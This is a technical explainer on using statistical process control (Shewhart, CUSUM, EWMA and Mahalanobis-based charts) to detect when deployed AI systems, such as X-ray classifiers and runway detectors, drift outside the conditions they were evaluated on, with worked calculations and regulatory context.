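# Monitoring whether a deployed AI system stays within the conditions it was evaluated on

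## What it means for an AI system to stay within its tested conditions

Post-deployment monitoring means checking whether the evidence developers gathered before releasing an AI system still applies once people are using it. Developers test a system on a limited range of inputs and operating conditions, called its evaluated envelope, but users may send it inputs outside that range. Statistical process control, a set of methods factories have used since the 1920s to detect changes in production, is one way to detect that a system has left its envelope. Much of the work applying these methods to AI comes from medicine, where a missed change can harm patients.

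### An adult X-ray system that receives children's images

A program that sorts chest X-rays into healthy and abnormal may be trained and tested on adults, then used by a hospital on images of children. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, simulated this case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024). They trained a neural network on adult X-rays and used its internal features to turn each image into a list of numbers. They then scored each new image by its distance from the average adult image. The adult images were the reference sample, the data that define "normal", and the researchers flagged any image whose score was more than three standard deviations from the reference mean.

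One of three separate questions about this hospital is whether a given image is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike those in the reference sample. The method flagged 89.4 percent of the children's images and about 11 percent of the adults'. On a day with 96 adults and 4 children, those rates would produce three or four correct flags and about ten mistaken ones, so a flag alone is weak evidence that the patient is a child. The children in the test set ranged from infants to 18-year-olds, and a 17-year-old's X-ray looks much like an adult's.

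Detecting a change in the stream of inputs requires looking at many images over time. Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day, averaged each day's scores into one number, and at a chosen date raised the share of children's images to between 3 and 5 percent. They tracked the daily averages with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations until they cross a threshold. The chart detected the change quickly, but it also raised several false alarms before the change took place. An unfamiliar input doesn't always mean that the stream has changed, since someone may have sent a knee X-ray to the chest program by mistake. The stream can also change without unfamiliar inputs. If the share of elderly patients doubles, every image may still resemble something in the reference sample.

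Neither result shows whether the program still performs well enough, because Zamzmi and colleagues did not measure how accurately it diagnosed the children. Measuring that requires comparing the program's answers with correct ones. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) did this in *From Adults to Children* for eight image models that they had adapted to adult X-rays only. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen image with a finding above a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing scores 50 percent, and a perfect model scores 100 percent. Every model lost more than 10 points on children. One of the best fell from about 92 to 79 percent, and another model fell from 81 to 39, which is worse than guessing. However, the adult and child images came from different collections, so some of the loss may reflect differences in equipment or labelling instead of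 age.

A commercial product did much better. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, ran a tool built for adults on X-rays of 958 children at a German hospital and found an AUROC of 96 percent at ages 7 to 14 and 91 percent at ages 2 to 6. At least one author was affiliated with Lunit, the tool's maker, though the paper says the company gave technical support and had no part in the design or analysis. But the maker's cut-off for adults suited children poorly. With it, the tool marked 309 children as having a relevant finding, and 134 of them had none. A higher cut-off raised the share of healthy children correctly cleared from 82 to 92 percent but lowered the share of real findings caught from 87.5 to 80 percent.

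*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of adult imaging tools used on children without adaptation. All but two reported lower performance, and the tools performed worst on children aged two and under. An alarm showing that a tool is being used on children is therefore a good reason to check its accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the tool, the child's age and the cut-off, but a monitor that looks only at inputs doesn't measure how any of these factors affects accuracy.

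### Input drift, label shift and concept drift

Some notation makes the ways in which conditions can change more exact. Let X be the input, such as an X-ray, and Y the correct output, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, P(Y) is how common each correct answer is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given a particular input. A classifier learns an approximation of P(Y|X) from its training data. The joint distribution of inputs and answers factors in two ways:

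P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Input drift is a change over time in P(X). *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that updates its screening procedure and may then order certain laboratory tests less often. This would change the mix of inputs to a model that relies heavily on those tests. Many writers call input drift "covariate shift" and add the assumption that P(Y|X) stays fixed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends dropping that assumption, since an unmeasured factor can change both the patient population and how patients' characteristics relate to the outcome.

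With label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not, as when a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. *Sequential label shift detection in classification data* uses the example of a dengue outbreak, which raises the share of infected patients at a hospital that has their blood counts but not yet their confirmed diagnoses. Suppose a sign is ten times as common in people with a disease as in people without it. If 5 percent of patients have the disease, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the sign a 34 percent chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the share to 20 percent, the chance rises to 71 percent. A model trained before the outbreak would now underestimate the risk, but as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* points out, anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the model's probabilities with the same rule, without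 retraining it.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and correct outputs. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts a patient's blood pressure partly from past medication. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, the same medication history will predict a different future pressure. The model's predictions will then be wrong even if the patients are exactly the kind it was tested on.

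Real changes seldom fit only one of these types. The dengue outbreak alters P(Y|X), as the arithmetic above shows, and usually P(X) as well, since more patients arrive with low platelet counts. The X-ray case involves both changes too. Children's images differ from adults', which is input drift. Young children also have a visible thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the tool may mistake its shadow for an enlarged heart or a widened mediastinum, the compartment between the lungs. A similar shadow should be read differently in a small child than in an adult, so the relation between image and diagnosis changes as well. The terms are also used loosely. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on measuring AI devices in use treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. The difference matters for monitoring because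 a monitor that looks only at inputs, however sensitive, cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) when P(X) stays the same.

### Common causes, special causes and control limits

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in 1924 to separate two sources of variation in a process, and he described the method in a 1931 book. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter of a stable process. Special-cause variation, which Shewhart called "assignable", comes from something new that an investigator can in principle find and remove, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material. A control chart plots a statistic of the process over time between two control limits, which the designer computes from the process's past variation. While the points stay inside the limits, the process counts as in control. A point outside them raises an alarm, and someone looks for a cause.

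Feng and colleagues brought this framework to clinical AI. Many hospital quality-improvement departments already used control charts to monitor surgery or intensive care. Feng and colleagues proposed that hospitals set up similar units for their algorithms, called "AI-QI" units, and matched each standard chart to a kind of change in X, in Y or in the relation between them. They also distinguished isolated errors, which affect one observation and which a simple chart or an outlier test can catch, from sustained errors, which show up only in a stream of observations. They acknowledged that hospital data are far less uniform than factory data, that an image has too many dimensions to chart directly, and that the correct answer may arrive long after the prediction. Zamzmi and colleagues name this paper among the work that led them to try control charts on X-rays.

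Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, separate setting up a chart (Phase I) from using it (Phase II). In Phase I, analysts collect a series of past observations, study how they vary, decide what counts as normal operation, and compute the limits. In Phase II, they plot new observations as these arrive and watch for departures from that baseline. Zwetsloot and colleagues add an earlier phase for choosing and checking the data and a later one for maintaining the chart. For the X-ray program, Phase I means choosing the adult images that form the reference sample and measuring how their scores vary, and Phase II begins with the first day of live use. Mistakes in Phase I carry over into Phase II. For example, if some children's images slip into the reference sample, the limits widen and the chart becomes less likely to flag children's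 images later.

Specification limits define whether a process is good enough, and users or regulators set them independently of how the process behaves. Control limits do not measure this. For the blood-pressure model, Feng and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer might specify that predictions fall within 5 mmHg of the measured value 95 percent of the time. A hypothetical model whose errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg would have three-sigma control limits at plus and minus 12 mmHg. It could stay in control for years while only 79 percent of its predictions met the 5 mmHg requirement. A better model, with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg, would have control limits at plus and minus 3 mmHg. If its average error moved from 0 to 2 mmHg, the chart would soon correctly signal a change, even though more than 99 percent of its predictions would still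 fall within 5 mmHg. Capability indices quantify how the width of the specification limits compares with the process's variation.

A false alarm on a control chart is an alarm when nothing has changed, and the in-control average run length (ARL0) is the average number of plotted points before one occurs. For a chart with three-sigma limits, Shewhart calculated a false-alarm probability of 0.003 per point, provided that the points are uncorrelated and follow a normal distribution. If the points are also independent, ARL0 is 1 divided by 0.003, or about 333 points. A hospital that plotted one point a day would face a false alarm about every eleven months. If it plotted each of its 100 daily images as a separate point, it would face one every three or four days.

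The figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the data are normally distributed. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that without this assumption, Shewhart's limits guarantee only that no more than about 11 percent of points from a stable process fall outside them. The X-ray experiment came close to this worst case, with a method that flagged 11 percent of adult images, or about one false alarm for every nine adults.

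Detection delay is the number of points or inputs between a real change and the alarm. In the blood-pressure example, once the average error has moved to 2 mmHg, each new prediction has about a 16 percent chance of crossing the upper limit, so the alarm comes after about six predictions on average. Narrower limits would shorten the delay but make false alarms more frequent. In a deployed system, the wait also includes the time needed to obtain each point. A chart of inputs can include an image as soon as it arrives, but a chart of prediction errors requires the correct answers, which may take years for outcomes such as death or a second cancer.

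### What regulators ask for

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout the systems' lifetime, once the Act's duties for such systems begin to apply. The article does not prescribe a statistical method.

In the United States, the FDA's general recommendation that manufacturers monitor AI medical devices after release exists only in draft. In guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA wrote, "In general, manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The Federal Register notice (2025) described the document as neither final nor ready for implementation. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next twelve months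 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

In a request for comment that closed in December 2025, the FDA said that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict behavior in a changing hospital. It asked manufacturers and hospitals what they measure in use, what triggers a closer look, and how they define a decline in performance, and said it was not proposing new policy. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that again invited views on monitoring after release. Part of the industry opposes a general duty to monitor devices after sale. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, told the agency that existing quality rules already provide for such surveillance and that "duplicative or prescriptive" additions could harm safety and innovation, according to Healthcare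 Dive.

The practical work is at an early stage. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real-world use. Two weeks earlier, it was looking for American hospitals to help develop a framework for this monitoring, as Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals that buy such devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has authority to take a device offline.

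## Turning the tested conditions into something measurable

To detect that a system has left the conditions it was evaluated on, a monitor needs a description of those conditions that software can check. Developers can list the permitted conditions, or they can measure how far each new input lies from a set of reference data. If they use reference data, they must decide which data count as normal, and that choice determines what an alarm means.

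### Declared operating conditions

A declared list usually takes the form of an operational design domain, a term from the car industry for the conditions under which an automated driving system should operate safely. It may restrict the system to certain weather, regions or times of day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites two standards on the subject, the British PAS 1883 (2020) and the international ISO 34503 (2023). The European Union's aviation safety agency has adapted the idea for machine learning.

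*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses such a domain for a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, and its roll, pitch and yaw also have limits. The image must show one whole runway with standard markings, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

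Engineers can inspect rules like these, and a regulator can certify them, but software can enforce only the conditions it can measure. Dario and colleagues had the position and attitude of the aircraft for each image but no weather data, so their monitor checked only the six geometric limits. When they later added artificial fog to the images, the monitor could not detect it, although the written domain excludes fog.

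A declared domain also differs from an evaluated envelope because it describes where designers intend a system to work, not what anyone has tested. Only 64 percent of the 12,212 training images for the runway program lay inside the declared limits, and Dario and colleagues discarded the rest. It is more dangerous when the domain covers conditions missing from the training data. The domain allows any runway with standard markings, but the final training set showed only 22 runways, so an unusual one could satisfy every rule and still be new to the program. Writing more rules helps only up to a point, since developers often turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the task.

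### Measuring distance from a reference sample

The alternative is to turn each input into a list of numbers, z, and compare it with the corresponding numbers for the reference sample. The numbers may be features that a person chose, such as an image's brightness, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar embeddings.

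Let μ be the average of the reference sample and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of an input from the reference sample is

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between an input and the average of the evaluation data. With several features, it also accounts for correlations between them, so it can detect an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary.

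Suppose a runway program's test images have two recorded features, the aircraft's distance from the runway and its height. In this invented sample, distance averages 1.5 nautical miles with a standard deviation of 0.6, and height averages 480 feet with a standard deviation of 200. The correlation between them, ρ, is 0.95, because aircraft descend as they approach. A new image comes from an aircraft 0.6 nautical miles out and 780 feet up. Each value is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, so separate checks on each feature would pass both. Together, however, the values imply a descent of about 12 degrees, which is unlike anything in the test images.

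For two features measured in standard deviations from their averages, u and v, the formula becomes

d² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)

With u = −1.5 and v = 1.5, d² is 90, so the distance d is about 9.5. An aircraft at the same height but 2.4 nautical miles out is also 1.5 standard deviations from the average on each feature, but its d is only 1.5 because it is on an ordinary three-degree descent. If the features follow a normal distribution, 99 percent of the reference images have a d below about 3.

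The same weakness affects monitors that test each feature of a data stream separately. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, calls such tests "strictly blind to changes in correlation structure". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) points out that drift can be a change in correlation alone, which people can hardly notice without a computer's help. An expert who knows which combination matters can declare it as a rule, as Dario and colleagues did by limiting the descent angle. A distance learned from data can also catch combinations that nobody thought to list.

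Cosine similarity is a simpler measure that many monitors use to compare embeddings:

cos(z, μ) = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It needs no covariance matrix, but it ignores length, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical. It suits embeddings better than physical measurements. In the landing example, the steep approach would have a similarity of 0.999997 to the average image, because heights in feet are much larger numbers than distances in nautical miles.

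To judge a group of inputs, analysts can use Hotelling's T², named after the statistician Harold Hotelling. For n inputs with average z̄,

T² = n (z̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z̄ − μ)

For a single input, T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The factor n accounts for averages varying less than individual inputs. One image at a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 is unremarkable, but if the average of 100 independent images is at that distance, T² is 25, the same as for one image at a distance of 5.

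Analysts should set the limit for such a measure from data they didn't use to fit the model. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), which applies T² to a computer model of a 3D-printing process, sets the limit at a chosen percentile of the values in a separate batch. Setting it from the fitting data would make normal variation look smaller than it is and cause extra false alarms.

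A single average can also mislead when the reference sample contains distinct clusters. If half the test images show day and half show night, an image taken at dusk may lie close to the average even though nobody tested the system at dusk.

### Two monitors tested in 2026

Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, used Mahalanobis distances to monitor programs that tell genuine speech from synthetic imitations. Each recording yields an embedding of 1,024 numbers. In many directions these embeddings barely vary, so a trivial deviation there can produce an enormous distance. To prevent this, the researchers replaced the covariance matrix with a blend:

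Σ̂ = (1 − α)Σ + αλI

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is the average variance per dimension, and α is 0.9. The blend gives 90 percent of the weight to a matrix that treats all directions alike, which stabilizes the distance but discards much of the information about correlations. In the landing example, with both features measured in standard deviations, the same blend would reduce the steep approach's distance from 9.5 to 2.2, and the ordinary approach's distance would be 2.0.

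Prokeš and colleagues measured each recording's distance to two references, one built from genuine recordings and one from fakes, instead of relying on one average. They set the limit for counting as close to each reference at the 95th percentile of the training recordings' own distances. The detector automatically handles recordings that are close to only one reference, and those close to both or neither go to review.

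They tried four detectors on three collections of recordings. Without the monitor, one detector accepted 62 percent of the fakes in one collection as genuine. With it, the detectors accepted fewer than 1 percent of fakes in every test. Much of this gain came from sending most recordings to review. In the most extreme case, the monitor cut the share of accepted fakes from 59 to 0.15 percent by raising an alert on 99.7 percent of recordings. The result was better for a detector tested on its own benchmark, where accepted fakes fell from 5.5 to 0.2 percent with alerts on 21 percent of recordings.

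Dario and colleagues compared their declared-conditions monitor with two learned ones on 2,212 test images. The runway program got about 20 percent of these images wrong. One learned monitor rejected images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) or amount of edges. The other rejected images for which the program's internal features fell outside the ranges found in correct detections. The first two columns of figures below are percentages of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

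| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected | Errors as a share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

An image outside the declared conditions was hardly more likely to cause an error than any other image. The three monitors together caught about half the errors but also needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues concluded that this rate of needless rejection is still too high for safety-critical use.

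The monitor of image properties did better on images that the researchers had deliberately degraded. With the heaviest noise, the program failed on 82 percent of images, and the monitor rejected every one. With a medium blur resembling frosted glass, the program failed on 39 percent of images, but the monitor caught less than a sixth of those failures, presumably because this blur barely alters the four properties. What a monitor can detect depends on which features it uses, as it did in the FDA researchers' X-ray study. Poorly chosen features can also cause constant alarms. In Pullu and colleagues' tests, a feature-by-feature method flagged every batch, altered or not, because of columns that resembled identification numbers.

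### Which data count as normal

Prokeš and colleagues' monitor raised alerts on about 80 percent of the evaluation recordings in one benchmark, even for detectors trained on that benchmark. The researchers had built the monitor's references from the benchmark's training recordings, which use different speakers and speech synthesizers. Yet the detectors could separate genuine from fake speech in the evaluation recordings with an error rate of about 4 percent. The evaluation recordings are by definition within the tested conditions, so references built from training data may cover a narrower range than what developers tested.

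Testing whether inputs stay within the evaluated conditions requires a reference sample drawn from the evaluation data, and that sample has to stay fixed until someone evaluates the system again. Many teams instead use data from the first weeks of live operation. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends collecting initial production data, though it also suggests training or validation data. Early production data reflect local equipment and users, so they are good for detecting a new scanner or a broken data feed. But they reveal only changes since launch. If a hospital sends children's images to an adult X-ray program from the first day, those images become part of the reference sample.

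A rolling window continually replaces the reference sample with recent data. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises companies that run AI agents to collect a baseline for two to four weeks, then update it weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It lists never updating the baseline as a common mistake, because legitimate changes would eventually trigger an alarm every day. This guidance is evidence that updating baselines is common practice, but it doesn't show that rolling baselines keep a system within its tested conditions.

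Suppose the average of an input feature rises by 0.05 standard deviations a week, and an alarm requires a difference of more than 0.5. Against a fixed reference sample, the difference passes that limit after ten weeks. Against the average of the previous four weeks, the difference is always 0.125, so the alarm never comes. After a year the inputs have moved by 2.6 standard deviations, and the monitor raises no alarm for inputs that would have triggered one at launch. Hinder and colleagues describe a growing window as one that keeps its starting point and adds new data. With such a window, the accepted range widens to include inputs on which nobody has evaluated the system.

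*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows can miss rapid changes, while small ones may miss gradual changes.

In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) compared several reference samples in a simulation. They split patient data among four sites and used a model that predicts whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour. They monitored the model's predictions instead of its inputs, but choosing a reference sample poses the same problem.

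| Reference sample | Changed batches detected | Unchanged batches left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation data from all sites | 90% | 65% |
| Evaluation data from the same site | 86% | 86% |
| First batch of production data | 66% | 80% |
| Evaluation data blended with recent production data | 82% | 79% |

Evaluation data from the same site gave the best balance. Data pooled from all four sites caused more false alarms, probably because an ordinary batch from one site differs from the mixture. But the results varied widely between runs, and two of the sites contributed only 11 and 14 patients to the evaluation data.

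The blended reference started with the pooled evaluation data and gradually gave more weight to production data. Rafael-Palou and colleagues updated it only when the monitor had detected no drift. That rule helps keep an abrupt change out of the reference sample, but a gradual one can enter in steps too small to detect. They simulated only abrupt changes, so their results don't measure this risk.

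A team can run a rolling chart to catch sudden faults alongside a fixed one built from the evaluation data. If the fixed chart raises an alarm every day because the users have changed, the alarms are correct, since the inputs are now outside the tested conditions. The team can then evaluate the system on the new inputs and, if the results are good enough, add those inputs to the reference sample.

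### Rare inputs and changes in the stream

Even with the right reference sample, a chart of averages can miss a dangerous input. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after two incidents, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On November 5, three of the cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction zone encounters involved no collisions or injuries.

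Suppose a fleet records 100,000 freeway scenes a day, and three of them show a closure and lie 10 standard deviations from the reference average on some feature. Those three scenes shift the day's average by 0.0003 standard deviations. If the scenes are independent, chance alone moves the daily average by about 0.003, ten times as much, so a chart of the daily average would not reveal them. A check on each scene would flag all three.

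An average can also reveal a change that is too small to notice in any single input. If a slightly misaligned camera shifts every scene by 0.02 standard deviations, no single scene looks strange, but the daily average moves by about six times its usual variation. In general, k unusual inputs among n, each δ standard deviations out, shift the average by kδ/n, while chance variation is about 1/√n. Larger batches therefore make a chart better at detecting small changes that affect every input, but worse at detecting a fixed number of unusual inputs. Averages can also hide a change if the window is badly placed. Hinder and colleagues warn that an unsuitable split between the old and new data can make drift vanish.

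*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that autonomous systems need checks on both individual scenes and the stream as a whole. A driverless car has to respond to a strange scene within moments, for instance by slowing down, whereas engineers can investigate an alarm about the stream. Even if a per-scene check wrongly flagged only one ordinary scene in a thousand, it would produce about 100 false flags a day in this fleet, too many for the cars to stop each time.

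A per-input check also doesn't help when a system mishandles a scene that looks familiar. A spokesperson quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) said Waymo's cars had driven on Californian highways for years before the company offered public freeway rides in November 2025. To resume freeway operations, Waymo will have to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely.

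A monitor can also track particular groups of inputs, rather than single inputs or the whole stream. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) note that failures often occur in a small part of the input space, where overall measures miss them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists checks on such "slices" among the techniques in its literature review. If the fleet normally meets three construction closures a day, a chart of that count would clearly show a jump to twelve, even though the average over all 100,000 scenes would barely move. But someone has to decide in advance to chart construction closures separately, so a monitor learned from data would still depend on part of the declared list.

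## How control charts detect a change in inputs

Control charts differ mainly in how much past data each plotted point includes. The Shewhart chart uses only the latest period and works best for large, sudden changes. The EWMA and CUSUM charts also use data from earlier periods, so they detect small, lasting changes sooner.

### The Shewhart chart

Let xᵢ be the number plotted for period i, such as a day's average distance from the reference sample, and let μ₀ and σ be its mean and standard deviation while the process is in control. The standardized value is

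yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ₀) / σ

and the chart raises an alarm when yᵢ is above 3 or below −3. The σ in this formula has to describe the number on the chart. If a hospital plots the average score of 100 independent images a day, σ is the standard deviation of single images divided by √100. Zwetsloot and colleagues accordingly describe the usual limits as three standard errors from the mean of the plotted statistic. An analyst who computed limits from single images and applied them to these daily averages would make them ten times too wide, and the chart would almost never raise an alarm.

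For normally distributed points, the unrounded chance of a false alarm is 0.0027 per point, which gives an ARL0 of 370 instead of 333. If the mean then rises by one σ, the upper limit is two σ above the new mean. Each point has a 2.3 percent chance of crossing it, so an alarm takes 44 points on average. The delay is long because each point is checked separately, so even ten days in a row at 2.5σ raise no alarm. Engineers can add run rules, which raise an alarm for patterns such as two out of three points beyond 2σ, but run rules also cause more false alarms.

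### EWMA and CUSUM

The EWMA chart, which Roberts proposed in 1959, plots a running average in which older points count for less:

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁, starting from z₀ = μ₀

With λ = 0.2, the latest point has a weight of 20 percent, the one before it 16 percent, and the one before that 12.8 percent. A larger λ makes the chart behave more like a Shewhart chart. An average varies less than single points do, so the limits can be closer to the mean:

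μ₀ ± Lσ √( [λ / (2 − λ)] · [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ] )

L sets the width of the limits. The second bracket narrows them for the first few points, then approaches 1. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limits settle at 0.98σ from the mean, about a third as far out as the Shewhart limits.

The CUSUM chart, which Page proposed in 1954, keeps two running sums, one for increases and one for decreases. Both start at zero:

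C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds the threshold h. A point adds to the upper sum only if it lies more than the allowance k above the mean. Any other point reduces the sum, though never below zero. While the process is in control, the average step is −k, so the sum keeps returning to zero. If the mean rises by δ, the average step becomes δ − k, and the sum takes roughly h / (δ − k) points to reach the threshold. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and a rise of one σ, the estimate is 10 points, compared with an exact average of 10.4.

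The allowance, k, determines which size of shift the chart detects best. According to Bourazas's university lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), k = δ/2 gives the shortest average delay in detecting a shift of size δ of any chart with the same ARL0. A k that is too large can make the chart very slow. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, an FDA-led team, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, simulated a daily measure whose mean fell by 0.6σ. With h = 4 and k = 0.6, the CUSUM chart took 26.5 days on average to detect the fall and gave a false alarm about every 404 days. With k = 1, it gave a false alarm only every 8,197 days but took 184 days to detect the fall. When k is larger than the shift, the sum tends to shrink even after the change, so it reaches the threshold only through a run of unusual days.

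*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, applies Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts to the same 15 numbers. The first seven come from a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The process mean then rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. None of the eight later points crosses the Shewhart limits. The upper CUSUM is 0.1 just before the change, then rises to 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 4.98 and 5.9, crossing its threshold of 5 on the fifth point after the change. The EWMA crosses its limit on the third point. Although the EWMA was faster in this sample, the two charts are almost equally fast over many samples.

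When a CUSUM chart raises an alarm, it also gives a rough estimate of the new mean. In this case the estimate was 55.2, and the true value was about 56.5. The number of points since the sum was last at zero suggests when the change began, which may help an investigator find the cause. This estimate of the timing can be quite wrong. In the textbook's data, the sum had been above zero since the second point, six points before the real change.

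The same chapter gives the average number of points before an alarm for shifts of different sizes. The CUSUM chart uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the EWMA chart uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ARL0) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA charts detect a one-sigma shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and also raise fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for shifts of about three sigma or more. It is also the better choice for a change that lasts only a day or two, such as a batch of images sent to the wrong system, because a single extreme point is enough to trigger an alarm. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore support the common advice to run a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM or EWMA chart. They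 describe the EWMA as simpler to understand but ad hoc, and the CUSUM as having some proven optimal properties for the shift it is tuned to.

A CUSUM chart with a "head start" is useful at launch or after a repair, when something may already be wrong. Both sums start at h/2 instead of zero, so a sum has only half as far to rise before it signals an existing problem. For a one-sigma shift, this reduces the average delay from 10.4 points to 6.35, while ARL0 falls only from 465 to 430. The head start would help, for example, if a program for adult X-rays received children's images from its first day.

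### Several features at once

The multivariate EWMA, which statisticians introduced in 1992, combines the EWMA's memory with the Mahalanobis distance. Let Xᵢ be the list of features for period i after subtracting the reference averages, and let Σ be their covariance matrix. The chart averages each feature over time, then measures how far the whole list of averages is from zero:

Zᵢ = λXᵢ + (1 − λ)Zᵢ₋₁

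T²ᵢ = [(2 − λ) / λ] · Zᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ Zᵢ

The factor in front accounts for the fact that averages vary less than single observations, and the first few points need the same correction as in the ordinary EWMA. The chart raises an alarm when T² exceeds a limit. Designers usually set this limit by simulating the in-control process and adjusting the limit until they get the ARL0 they want.

In the runway example from the previous section, distance and height had a correlation of 0.95. Suppose a faulty sensor makes every aircraft appear 0.15 standard deviations closer and 0.15 standard deviations higher than it is. Separate EWMA charts for distance and height would each settle only 0.15σ from the mean, far inside their limits at 0.98σ. But because height usually falls with distance, the combined shift is unusual, with a Mahalanobis distance of about 0.95. With λ = 0.2, the fault raises the average T²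 from 2 to about 10, and the share of points with a T² above 10 rises from under 1 percent to more than 40 percent.

This advantage shrinks as features are added. With 1,024 features, the length of the speech embeddings in Prokeš and colleagues' study, T² would average 1,024 in control with a standard deviation of about 45, so an extra 8 would be too small to notice. One alternative is to reduce each image to a single distance and plot that on an ordinary chart, though a distance does not show which direction the inputs moved.

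### Counting unfamiliar images

Many monitors classify each input as familiar or unfamiliar and plot the daily share of unfamiliar ones. Suppose a hospital sends 100 images a day to an AI system, and 0.5 percent of them are normally unfamiliar. The three-sigma upper limit for the share is

0.005 + 3 √(0.005 × 0.995 / 100) = 0.026

Two unfamiliar images in a day are within the upper limit, and three are above it. The lower limit would be negative, so the chart has none.

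Three-sigma limits suggest a false alarm every 370 days, but that figure assumes a normal distribution. Counts this small follow a binomial distribution, which is strongly skewed:

P(0) = 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.606

P(1) = 100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹ = 0.304

P(2) = 4,950 × 0.005² × 0.995⁹⁸ = 0.076

P(3 or more) = 0.014

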